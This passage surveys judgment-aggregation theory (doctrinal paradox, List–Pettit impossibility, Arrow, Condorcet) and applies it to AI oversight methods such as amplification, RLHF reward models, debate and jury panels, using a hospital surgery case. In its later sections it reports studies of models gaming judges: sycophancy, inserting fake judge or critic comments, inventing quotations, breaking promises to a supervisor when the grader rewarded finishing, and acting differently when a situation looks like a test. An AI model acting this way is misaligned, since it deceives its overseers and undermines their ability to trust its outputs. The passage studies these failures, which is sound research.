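Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it in the 1980s using an example in which three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. According to *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017), the paradox arose in practice in the US Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante*. Legal doctrine required a new trial if the defendant's confession was coerced and had affected the outcome of the first trial.

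The hospital has a problem whichever vote it follows. If it operates, it can give the family two reasons, each accepted by most of its experts, but most of the experts would not operate. If it doesn't operate, most of the experts reject each reason it could give, because most think care is worth having and most think the burden is acceptable.

When a group votes separately on three premises, it can even adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each of three employees doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet every premise passes by two votes to one, which commits the group to buying the device.

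The problem can arise without voting. To save time, a protocol might give each part to a different expert. If B answers P and C answers Q, both say yes and the combined advice is to operate, though neither of them would. If the protocol picks two different experts at random, it recommends surgery half the time, although only one expert in three wants it.

Averaging the experts' numbers also leads to surgery. The average value of *w*, the worth of a year in care, is about 0.27, so 0.1 + 0.3*w* in the earlier formula is about 0.18. This is more than the average burden *b*, which is about 0.133.

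This result has some justification. On the common scale, A thinks surgery is better by 0.24, while B and C think it is worse by only 0.04 and 0.06, so averaging lets A's strong preference outweigh two weak ones. Because the formula is linear, averaging the three final scores gives the same answer as averaging the parts. But averaging also rewards exaggeration. If C claimed a *w* of −0.7 instead of −0.2, the comparison would become 0.13 against 0.133 and the advice would change.

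Using the median, or middle value, protects against exaggeration but brings the paradox back. The median *w* is 0.2 and the median *b* is 0.1, which together favour surgery by 0.16 to 0.1. But the three experts' median score for surgery is 0.16, lower than their median of 0.20 for not operating.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that a whole class of voting rules has this problem. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who must judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "both P and Q" and "not both P and Q". Each person's judgements are:

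- complete, so the person accepts each proposition or its negation;
- consistent, so the person never accepts both;
- deductively closed, so the person accepts whatever follows from his or her other judgements.

The group's judgements should have the same three properties. List and Pettit then place three conditions on the rule that produces them:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of such judgements.
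- **Anonymity.** Only the judgements matter, and it makes no difference who holds which.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on what the members think of that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.

No rule can meet all these requirements. The woman's case shows why for a group of three. P and Q each have two supporters, and so does "not both" (B and C). Under anonymity and systematicity, the outcome can depend only on the number of supporters, so the rule must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires the group to accept "both P and Q". That implies P, which the group has rejected.

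The theorem belongs to the same tradition as Arrow's theorem about combining people's rankings. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) describes a later result by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees, who dropped the anonymity condition and kept the others. The only rules that met the remaining conditions were dictatorships, in which one fixed person's judgements always become the group's.

Grandi (2014) proves in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* that majority voting never produces a contradiction if the logical links among the questions can be written as conditions that each involve at most two of them. "If P, then Q" is such a condition, but "If P and Q, then operate" involves three questions. A method that derives one answer from two or more others will usually need links of the second kind, which lack this guarantee.

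Anyone can check three questions by hand, but a large decomposition might contain thousands. Endriss, Grandi and Porello show in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) that deciding whether a set of questions is safe is typically highly intractable. This result concerns the worst case, so particular decompositions may be much easier to check.

### The ways out

A group can avoid this conclusion by giving up one of the theorem's requirements. List and Pettit describe most of the options below, and List adds the one based on compromise.

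| Way out | What the group gives up | Result for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the members' views into line first | Universal domain | No result until someone's view changes |
| Let one expert decide | Anonymity | Surgery if A decides, no surgery if B or C does |
| Vote on the premises and derive the rest | Systematicity | Surgery |
| Require a large majority | Completeness | No verdict |
| Choose the consistent set of judgements closest to the members' own | Systematicity | A three-way tie |
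| Accept every majority judgement and what follows from it | Consistency | Operate and don't operate |
| Accept every majority judgement but not what follows from it | Deductive closure | No surgery, but with the reasons for surgery accepted |

List and Pettit consider the last two unattractive because contradictory judgements can't guide anyone's actions. The others are workable, though each has a cost.

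Views can be brought into line without full agreement, as long as the members could be arranged in a row so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. In a group with an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. A, B and C can't be arranged this way. Each is alone on one question (C on P, B on Q and A on the operation), so each would have to stand at an end, and a row has only two ends. If C came to think the burden unacceptable, the order A, B, C would work and the group would adopt B's judgements. But sharing more evidence can't be relied on to change C's mind, because a value disagreement by definition survives agreement about the facts.

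Requiring a large enough majority to accept each proposition avoids contradictions. With two premises and a conclusion, the majority must be more than two-thirds, which in a group of three means everyone. A, B and C are not unanimous on any of these questions, so the hospital would have to treat the patient without a verdict.

The compromise rule counts the disagreements between the group's answers and each expert's on the three questions. The total would be four whether the group adopted A's, B's or C's judgements. The group would then need a tie-break, which would decide whether the woman has surgery.

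Voting on the premises is the closest match to recursive oversight. List and Pettit think it can work well when members agree on which questions should come first. The group's reasons will then support its conclusion. But members can manipulate the vote. C doesn't want the hospital to operate and can prevent it by pretending to find the burden unacceptable. Q would then fail by two votes to one. List explains that any rule has this weakness if the group's answer to one question depends on what members think about other questions.

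Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, argues that impossibility results mean there are too many ways to combine a group's judgements, not that there is no way. Each way may give a different answer. In the woman's case, the hospital can choose from several defensible rules, but by choosing one it may also be choosing her treatment.

### Whoever chooses the questions can choose the answer

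A group must decide what the premises are before it can vote on them. List and Pettit say there is no independent way to tell a premise from a conclusion. One person may start from views about care and pain and use them to decide whether to operate. Another may be more confident that the operation would be wrong than that either premise is true, and so conclude that one of the premises must be false.

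Splitting a question gives power to whoever chooses the parts. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, studies how a group's conclusions change with the propositions put to it. In one of his examples, the chair of a bank's board wants the board to conclude that inflation is coming. A majority would reject that conclusion if asked directly, so the chair instead asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth would bring inflation. A different majority says yes to each, which commits the board to expecting inflation.

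Even two ways of asking for the same information can lead to different results. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008) argue in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation* that a good rule should give the same result under equivalent framings. The woman's case shows how easily a rule can fail to do this.

Suppose the hospital keeps P but, instead of Q, asks whether the value of life in care and the burden of surgery support the same decision. A says yes, because A thinks both support operating. B, who objects only to the burden, and C, who objects only to life in care, both say no. A majority (A and B) therefore says that life in care is worth having, and a majority (B and C) says that the two considerations support opposite decisions. Together, these answers imply that the burden is unacceptable, so the hospital should not operate.

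Each expert's answers to either pair of questions determine their answers to the other. Yet the advice changes from "operate" to "don't operate" when the second pair replaces the first, even though no expert has changed their mind or answered insincerely.

In amplification, a human chooses the smaller questions at first, but Christiano and colleagues suggest that a sophisticated AI system might eventually do this too. A system that learned which recommendations people like could then learn to choose questions that lead to them. A reviewer who checked the answer to every smaller question might find nothing wrong, because the bias would be in the choice of questions.

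### Ten premises that almost everyone accepts

High agreement on each part doesn't prevent the problem. Suppose a hospital's triage policy depends on ten value premises, and 90% of experts endorse each one, independently of the others. The share who endorse all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Every premise would pass by a large margin, even though about 65% of the experts reject at least one. With only seven premises, about 48% of the experts would accept them all.

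The result depends heavily on independence, which is a strong assumption. When 90% of experts agree with each premise, the share who accept the whole policy can be anywhere from zero, if a different tenth rejects each premise, to 90%, if the same tenth rejects them all.

With ten premises and a conclusion, 90% support falls short of List's threshold for large majorities. More than ten-elevenths of the experts, or about 91%, must accept each proposition to guarantee that there are no contradictions. A simpler precaution is to ask the experts about the whole policy as well as the parts. If 90% accept each part but only 35% accept the whole, the hospital at least knows that it has a problem.

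The premises may also accumulate over months, with nobody looking at them together. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. A majority may oppose those cuts, even if each member's views are consistent. A government that consulted an AI adviser on one policy at a time could also end up with inconsistent policies, even if a majority supported each piece of advice.

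### Conflicts that no single part contains

In some decompositions, the experts agree on every sub-question. Suppose the hospital asks A, B and C whether more time living independently would be good for the woman, and whether it matters to spare her pain. All three say yes to both, so the questions look easy. But surgery offers a better chance of an independent year and also causes more pain. Neither answer settles how much pain that chance is worth. The disagreement appears only when someone combines the answers, and that person has to make the contested judgement alone.

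In amplification, that person is H, and later the model that imitates H. Checking the leaves more carefully would not help. The hospital would have to ask several experts to combine the answers, then compare their results.

Some value questions also lose their meaning when asked separately. A surgeon might think six painful weeks acceptable if the patient will probably go home afterwards, but not if she will probably go into care. If asked only whether the burden is acceptable, the surgeon would have to guess what benefit it would bring. The invented case avoids this problem by giving each expert a fixed number for the burden, whatever the outcome, but real experts may weigh the burden differently depending on the outcome.

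Christiano and colleagues observe that solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it whole. They say the trained system may learn to consider problems whole even though it was trained on pieces. That could also help with connected values, but the system would still be learning from answers that people assembled from separate pieces.

### What splitting can still do

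A defender of recursive oversight can reply that these objections are to how the answers are combined, and that splitting the question is useful even if nobody combines them. Splitting separates the forecast, which all three experts accept, from the two judgements they disagree on. Experts can then check the forecast with the usual methods, and no vote about values will affect it.

Splitting the question also shows why people disagree. B and C would both vote against the operation, but their answers to P and Q show that B objects to the burden of surgery and C to life in care. If a gentler procedure halved the burden, B would choose surgery, by 0.16 to 0.1, while C would still narrowly refuse it, by 0.04 to 0.05. Better care homes might do more to change C's mind.

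This reply is convincing if the protocol keeps each expert's answers and shows them to whoever has to decide. An adviser could then make its recommendation conditional on P and Q instead of presenting it as settled. But in amplification as Christiano and colleagues designed it, X learns only the final answers, and the decomposition is discarded after training. Unless developers also trained X to report the disputed parts, the woman's family would hear "operate" without learning that two of the three experts had each rejected one of the reasons for it.

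## What do models learn when their graders disagree?

When a hospital puts a decision to a debate or a vote, it gets one verdict, whereas a developer training a model turns thousands of verdicts into rewards. If A, B and C are among the graders, their disagreement about full-time care can affect every later patient like the 82-year-old woman.

### One score for everyone

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), graders typically see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model to these choices and then trains the adviser to earn high scores from it.

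The usual way of fitting the scores assumes that a grader prefers answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

exp *u*(*a*) / (exp *u*(*a*) + exp *u*(*b*)),

where *u*(*a*) is the score of *a*. Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and a bigger gap makes the choice more predictable. The developer looks for the scores that make the graders' actual choices most likely.

The formula has only one *u*, so it models the graders as people who share a scale and sometimes misread it. Suppose A, B and C repeatedly choose between "operate" and "do not operate" for patients like the woman. A third of the choices favour surgery, so the fitted score for not operating is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. Three identical doctors who each chose surgery a third of the time would produce the same gap. An adviser trained hard enough on these scores will advise against surgery every time, whichever group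 did the grading.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the graders' choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as a grader's identity or a lapse of attention. The paper proves that hidden context does little harm when it varies the value of every answer in the same way, because the reward model still ranks answers by their average value. That condition is reasonable for tired graders, but it doesn't hold for A, B and C, who disagree far more about some answers than others.

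### A vote nobody called

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove more generally that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. Under this voting rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

Suppose the graders compare three options for the woman: no surgery (X), a smaller operation (Y) and the major operation (Z). Sixty percent of the graders rank X first, Y second and Z third, and the other 40% rank Y first, Z second and X third.

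| Option | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: no surgery | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Y: smaller operation | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Z: major operation | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The smaller operation wins, although most graders prefer no surgery to it. If the developer leaves out the major operation, no surgery wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Including the major operation therefore changes the advice, even though no grader ranks it first. When fitted to these three options, the formula also predicts that about 58% of the graders would choose the smaller operation over no surgery, but only 40% would.

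This result has some merit, because everyone ranks the smaller operation first or second, while 40% rank no surgery last. A committee might well choose Y as a compromise, but it would know that it was compromising. In training, compromises can win without anyone deciding that they should, and the outcome depends on which answers the developer happened to include.

Graders can also manipulate a Borda count. If the 60% pretended to prefer the major operation to the smaller one, the averages would become 1.2 for X, 0.8 for Y and 1.0 for Z, and X, their first choice, would win.

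Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Low-income students may then never learn how to pay for college, even though reading about the grant would only slightly inconvenience the others.

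The woman's case has a similar imbalance. Averaging the experts' numbers favours surgery because A's preference is by far the strongest, but comparisons record only that two of the three experts oppose it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. A developer who wants strength of feeling to count would have to ask for ratings, which graders can exaggerate. It also isn't obvious that strength should count. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

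### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model learn a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, it learns an average and a variance. An answer that graders value very differently should get a large variance, which more data won't eliminate.

They tested the idea on a public dataset in which graders had judged half the comparisons by how helpful the answers were and the other half by how harmless. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of a set of prompts written to trick chatbots. The new method detected the mixture without any information about which standard graders had used. In the version with averages and variances, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data,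 but only 53% on the combined data.

The researchers then ranked answers by the low end of their score distributions, so that an answer scored well only if almost nobody would object to it. Used with another version of the method, this ranking cut the 25.1% to 13.4%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%.

The graders in this test disagreed because they had different instructions, which is simpler than a conflict of values. A large variance also doesn't show why the graders disagreed. They may have opposing values, some may be careless, or the question may be ambiguous. Siththaranjan and colleagues encourage developers to read the answers concerned to find out. Recording who made each choice would also help. If the same people take the same side in case after case, as some of the physicians studied by Chandak and colleagues seemed to, carelessness is an unlikely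 explanation.

### What an adviser can exploit

Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors or biases instead of being right. When graders disagree about values, it may be unclear what being right means, but an adviser can still win approval in ways the graders would reject if they noticed.

The most familiar way to win approval from graders who disagree is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. If a question contains clues about the grader's values, an adviser could recommend surgery to grader A and advise grader C against it, and both would approve. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments, model debaters that received a description of the judge's views tended to pick the side the judge would favour, which suggests that models can do this. The researchers didn't train the models, so the study doesn't show how much training adds to this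 tendency.

An AI adviser should adjust its advice to the patient's values, but training rewards it for matching the grader's values, and in medicine the grader is often not the patient.

An adviser could also present a value judgement as a fact. "Surgery is medically indicated" sounds like a finding, but in this case it depends on *w*, the worth of a year in full-time care. A would not notice anything missing. The woman's family might accept this without realising that they could disagree.

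The closest evidence comes from mathematics. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to use authoritative language while its AI judge increasingly accepted unjustified claims. In an example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a model working out a city's population calculated 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550 and arrived at 1,550 instead of 12,000. A weak judge accepted the short, tidy solution. A better judge would catch that error, but an unsupported claim that a treatment is "medically indicated" is harder to catch because it contains no false number.

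An adviser can also frame correct figures to suit each judge. For one judge, it might stress the chance of being alive in a year, which is 60% with surgery and 20% without. For another, it might stress the chance of ending up in full-time care, which is 30% with surgery and zero without.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found something similar in debates between models not specially trained to debate. In 6 of 12 mistaken verdicts on one set of questions, the dishonest debater had won through its reading of an ambiguous question. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute makes a theoretical argument in a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, that debaters can steer towards a judge's blind spots whenever the judge makes systematic errors. According to Carro and colleagues, he and his co-authors called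 for solutions to judge hacking in a 2026 paper and suggested juries as one.

UK AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, includes moral blind spots among the flaws that human judges can pass on to a model. A debater can benefit from C's view of full-time care whether or not that view is a blind spot.

Finally, an adviser could learn to be too vague to offend anyone. Suppose it can answer "operate", "do not operate" or "this depends on many factors", and all three experts rank the vague answer second. Its Borda count is 1, compared with 1.33 for "do not operate" and 0.67 for "operate", so ordinary fitting would still favour "do not operate". A rule that ranks answers by their least favourable grader would choose the vague answer, because each definite answer is some expert's last choice. The same rule that helped against harmful answers could therefore encourage evasion. This is a prediction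 from the arithmetic, and real graders may dislike vagueness enough to prevent it. Graders would also need to rank an answer that explains the disagreement above one that merely avoids it, since both might be everyone's second choice.

### Siding with the grader

As long as graders and users want the same thing, a model that seeks its grader's approval behaves just like one that tries to help its users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning. This reinforcement learning aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that its grader rewarded one thing while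 users, or the company's leaders, wanted the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Any difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose wishes the model follows.

Many of the tests concerned programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. These choices have no correct answer, so the model could not use knowledge of programming to decide whose preference to follow. This makes the tests unusually relevant to disagreements about values. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model sided more with the grader on average.

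In another test, the model could keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the late version's honesty depended much more on what it expected the grader to reward. The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents.

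Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The grader in the coding-style tests was an automated program, and safety training might have changed the results. A medical adviser trained on human judgements may behave differently. But if it did learn to put the grader first, and its graders shared A's values, it could keep recommending surgery to a family who had clearly said they agreed with C. Ordinary tests might miss this, because the model would give the approved answer whenever the situation looked like a test.

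### Training with debate

An opponent could make this kind of exploitation harder by pointing out a bluff or a hidden premise to the judge. Without an opponent, a model can learn to please the judge without becoming more accurate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) reports that self-play training raised the share of answers a judge passed from 72% to 94%, while the share of answers that were correct stayed at 20%.

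*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports some early success in training debaters. Kenton and colleagues (2026) then tested whether debate protects the judge as training continues. They trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, with a smaller AI model as the judge. In the version without debate, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who argued that the solution was wrong and received the remaining share. The researchers kept the correct answers out of both versions of the training so they could use them to measure the results independently.

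Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the rewards kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or from a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and largely stayed there. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The critic's stabilizing effect matters more than the small two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

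Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with less reassuring results. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections and did so more as training went on. The Wells team's model could already solve most of the problems before training, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team weakened it by limiting its reasoning. Kenton's team used harder problems and more capable models.

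The two studies disagree less than this suggests. Solutions improved in both, and Kenton's critics also exploited the judge at first. They wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate until the researchers limited the objections to 150 words. Even then, critics almost stopped conceding that a solution was correct, although they were instructed to. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations, and a round of rebuttal partly made up for the judge's weakness. Extra length and other rhetorical tricks also swayed human judges in Liu and colleagues' detective stories.

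Kenton and colleagues conclude that a debater will probably learn to hack the judge unless the rules prevent it. Wells's results fit that conclusion, while Kenton's show that suitable rules can work, at least in mathematics. This training could still improve an adviser that gives only its final answer, even if its critics were unreliable. But if a hospital also showed the criticisms to families, the critics would need to be honest.

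Mathematics may also be a favourable case. Kenton and colleagues found that even a model instructed to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems correctly, probably because that was the easiest way to win. In the woman's case, the easiest way to win may be to work out what the judge values. The researchers warn that on subjective questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or sycophantic arguments.

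Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give another reason for caution in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their tests of finished models on programming and logic, adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the share of wrong answers the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving a wrong answer is especially harmful in training because it teaches the model to repeat the error, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them.

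If a critic objects that life in full-time care may be worse than death, the judge can't check this the way one can check a claim about a computer program or a logic puzzle. But a critic can make the narrower objection that, given A's estimate of the operation's burden, the advice to operate depends on *w* being above zero. The judge can confirm that with arithmetic, whatever he or she thinks of full-time care, and a developer could reward the critic for pointing it out.

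## What can a panel of experts achieve?

Debate, recursive oversight and training on human verdicts all ultimately depend on somebody's judgement, and a single expert may be tired, careless or eccentric. Hospitals convene committees for this reason, and Konstantinos Voudouris and his co-authors have suggested juries as a protection against judge hacking. A panel can be much more reliable than its members, but the mathematics behind this assumes that they are all looking for the same answer.

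### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority vote is. Suppose five judges answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

The terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five judges are right. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 32%, so the panel is right less often than any single judge. Both effects grow as judges are added.

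| Panel size | Panel right, if each judge is right 70% of the time | Panel right, if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

A panel becomes more accurate as it grows only under certain conditions:

- The question has two possible answers, and one of them is right.
- Each judge is right more than half the time.
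- The judges' errors are independent.
- Each judge votes for the answer he or she believes.

Doctors' errors are rarely independent, because doctors learn from the same textbooks and read the same trials. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, use a formula that shows how much this matters. If *K* judges are each wrong with probability ε, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, the share of wrong votes has a variance of

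ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*.

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging five judges cuts the variance of the error to a fifth of a single judge's. If ρ is 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the variance only as much as averaging about 1.7 independent judges would, and a panel of any size reduces it less than two independent judges would.

Voting can still correct many mistakes when experts share the same values. Suppose five doctors all weigh life in full-time care as expert A does, but each misreads one in five cases like the 82-year-old woman's. If their errors are independent, the majority will give the answer that fits A's values 94% of the time.

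### The luck of the panel

Now suppose that no expert makes mistakes, but the profession is divided. For patients like the woman, 60% of doctors would advise against surgery and 40% would operate, although they all accept the same forecast. If a hospital picks five of them at random, the panel will return the minority's verdict 32% of the time.

The arithmetic is the same as for judges who are right 40% of the time, but here nobody has made a mistake that a vote could cancel. The woman's treatment depends on which five doctors the hospital picks. Two such panels at different hospitals would give opposite advice 43% of the time. Two doctors working alone would disagree 48% of the time, so replacing each doctor with a panel of five does little to help similar patients get similar advice.

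The physicians in Chandak and colleagues' study were somewhat less divided. Their median case had a split equivalent to 18 to 7, and a majority of five physicians drawn at random from those 25 would side with the minority 11% of the time.

A bigger panel's verdict depends less on the luck of who is picked. If 101 doctors were chosen at random from a profession split 60 to 40, the minority view would win the vote only 2% of the time. A panel of that size is therefore a good guide to what most of the profession thinks, but a survey could also find that out.

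Even if there are moral facts, it is hard to argue that the majority of a panel of doctors is probably right about them. If each doctor judged independently and was right 60% of the time, Condorcet's jury theorem would make the majority's answer practically certain after a vote of 600 to 400. But doctors absorb their values from the same teachers and culture, so their judgments are far from independent. Nor does anyone know that doctors are right more than half the time about what makes life worth living.

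Professional majorities have also reversed. In 1961, Donald Oken found that about 90% of doctors at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In 1979, Dennis Novack and colleagues found that 97% of the doctors they surveyed preferred to tell them. Treatments had improved by then, so values were not the only thing that changed. Still, anyone who applied Condorcet's theorem to each survey would have been almost certain of opposite answers.

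### Who sits on medical panels

Nobody picks real medical panels at random, and their composition seems to affect their advice. In 1995, Ian Coulter and colleagues compared two panels that rated when spinal manipulation is appropriate for low back pain. The all-chiropractor panel rated more uses appropriate than the panel drawn from several professions. In 1996, James Kahan and colleagues studied several procedures and found that doctors who performed a procedure rated it appropriate more often than other doctors on the same panels did. Susan Norris and colleagues reported in 2012 that breast screening guidelines were more likely to recommend routine mammograms for women in their forties if radiologists were among the authors.

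These studies don't isolate the effect of values. A surgeon may know better than a family doctor how well an operation works, have a financial interest in it, or care more about a small chance of cure. A rating of "appropriate" mixes all of these. Whatever the cause, the choice of specialties partly determines the recommendation, which is a practical problem for anyone who has to choose a panel.

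Fazelpour and Fleisher warn that developers can lose a perspective before anyone votes by failing to recruit people who hold it. They also distinguish belonging to a group from having the knowledge that members of the group often gain. Adding one disabled doctor to a panel doesn't guarantee that the panel will hear what life in full-time care is like, since that doctor may never have experienced it.

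### Three options or more

A hospital often has more than two options, and a panel then faces another difficulty. In 1951, the American economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn each member's ranking of the options into a ranking for the group. He asked for four things:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and the group's ranking is always consistent. If the group puts X above Y and Y above Z, it also puts X above Z.
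- If every member puts X above Y, so does the group.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how the members order those two, whatever they think of Z.
- No single member's ranking always becomes the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions when there are at least three options.

Majority voting can produce inconsistent preferences. Suppose one expert ranks no surgery first, a smaller operation second and the major operation third. A second expert prefers the smaller operation, then the major one, then no surgery. The third thinks the smaller operation would put the woman through pain for too little benefit, so ranks the major operation first, no surgery second and the smaller operation third. By two votes to one, this panel prefers no surgery to the smaller operation, the smaller operation to the major one, and the major operation to no surgery. Whichever option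 the hospital chooses, two of the three experts would prefer a particular alternative.

Suppose majority preferences among three options form a circle. If the chair puts two of them to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third will win, so the chair can choose the result by choosing the order. The Borda count avoids such circles but breaks Arrow's condition about unrelated options, which is why adding the major operation to the list changed the winner in the earlier example about reward models.

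Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when the only question is whether to operate. With two options and an odd number of voters, majority voting meets all four conditions. The problem also doesn't arise if the options lie on a line, such as from least to most invasive, and each expert likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The middle expert's favourite then beats every alternative in a majority vote. In the example, the expert who wants the major operation or nothing breaks this pattern.

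A panel can also avoid the theorem's result by using ratings instead of rankings, though members can exaggerate their ratings. Panels may still be useful, but the theorem means that someone has to choose which condition to give up, and that choice can affect the patient.

### People judging debates in groups

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested panels combined with debate in experiments with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it only paid for research and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement over three rounds. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built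 a reliable supersonic aircraft.

The judges chose a statement before the debate and again at the end. Some judged alone, and others discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with other people or exchanged short arguments with two AI models. For comparison, some people questioned a single AI consultant instead of reading a debate.

| Protocol | Right before | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
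| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains were statistically significant only for single judges who answered the question debated and for the two kinds of vote. These single judges started below 50%, the score expected from guessing. After the debate they scored 57.6%, or 53 right answers out of 92, which still isn't clearly better than guessing. About 21% of them switched from a wrong answer to a right one and 4% did the reverse, so there is stronger evidence that debate corrected mistakes than that it made people reliable. People who questioned the consultant became no more accurate, but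 their confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The researchers sorted 216 people who had already given their verdicts into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then counted each group's votes. The group members never met. Individually, these people gained 13 points from the debate, while the groups' majority verdicts gained 19. The confidence-weighted verdict was right in 47 groups and the unweighted one in 45, so weighting made little difference.

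The group's composition mattered far more. When most members began with a correct general belief, a simple majority vote after the debate gave the right verdict 83% of the time, compared with 42% when most began with a mistaken one.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Participants were right 63.0% of the time before talking with one another and 62.2% afterwards, yet their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Carro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which very short discussions in small groups improved collective estimates, so the effect of discussion may depend on the task.

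The researchers could count right answers because every question in the study was factual. They considered subjective questions but decided these would need a different design and different measures. Judges with a confidence of at least 75 after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in that analysis. Trusting confident judges is sensible for such questions but may not carry over to disputes about values. In a dispute about the woman's operation, weighting by confidence would give the most influence to whichever expert felt surest about the worth of a year in full-time care, and A and C may both feel very sure.

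### What happens to a correct minority

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges. Most models could already answer these questions correctly, so the researchers instructed some to hold correct beliefs about the topic and others to hold mistaken ones. No type of model panel became significantly more accurate over the whole procedure. The majority vote of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

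Debate had mixed results for single models without these instructions. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The researchers then looked at judges who were outnumbered after the debate. In uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. In diverse panels, the judges came from a pool of five models and had different demographic profiles, with traits such as religion and political affiliation.

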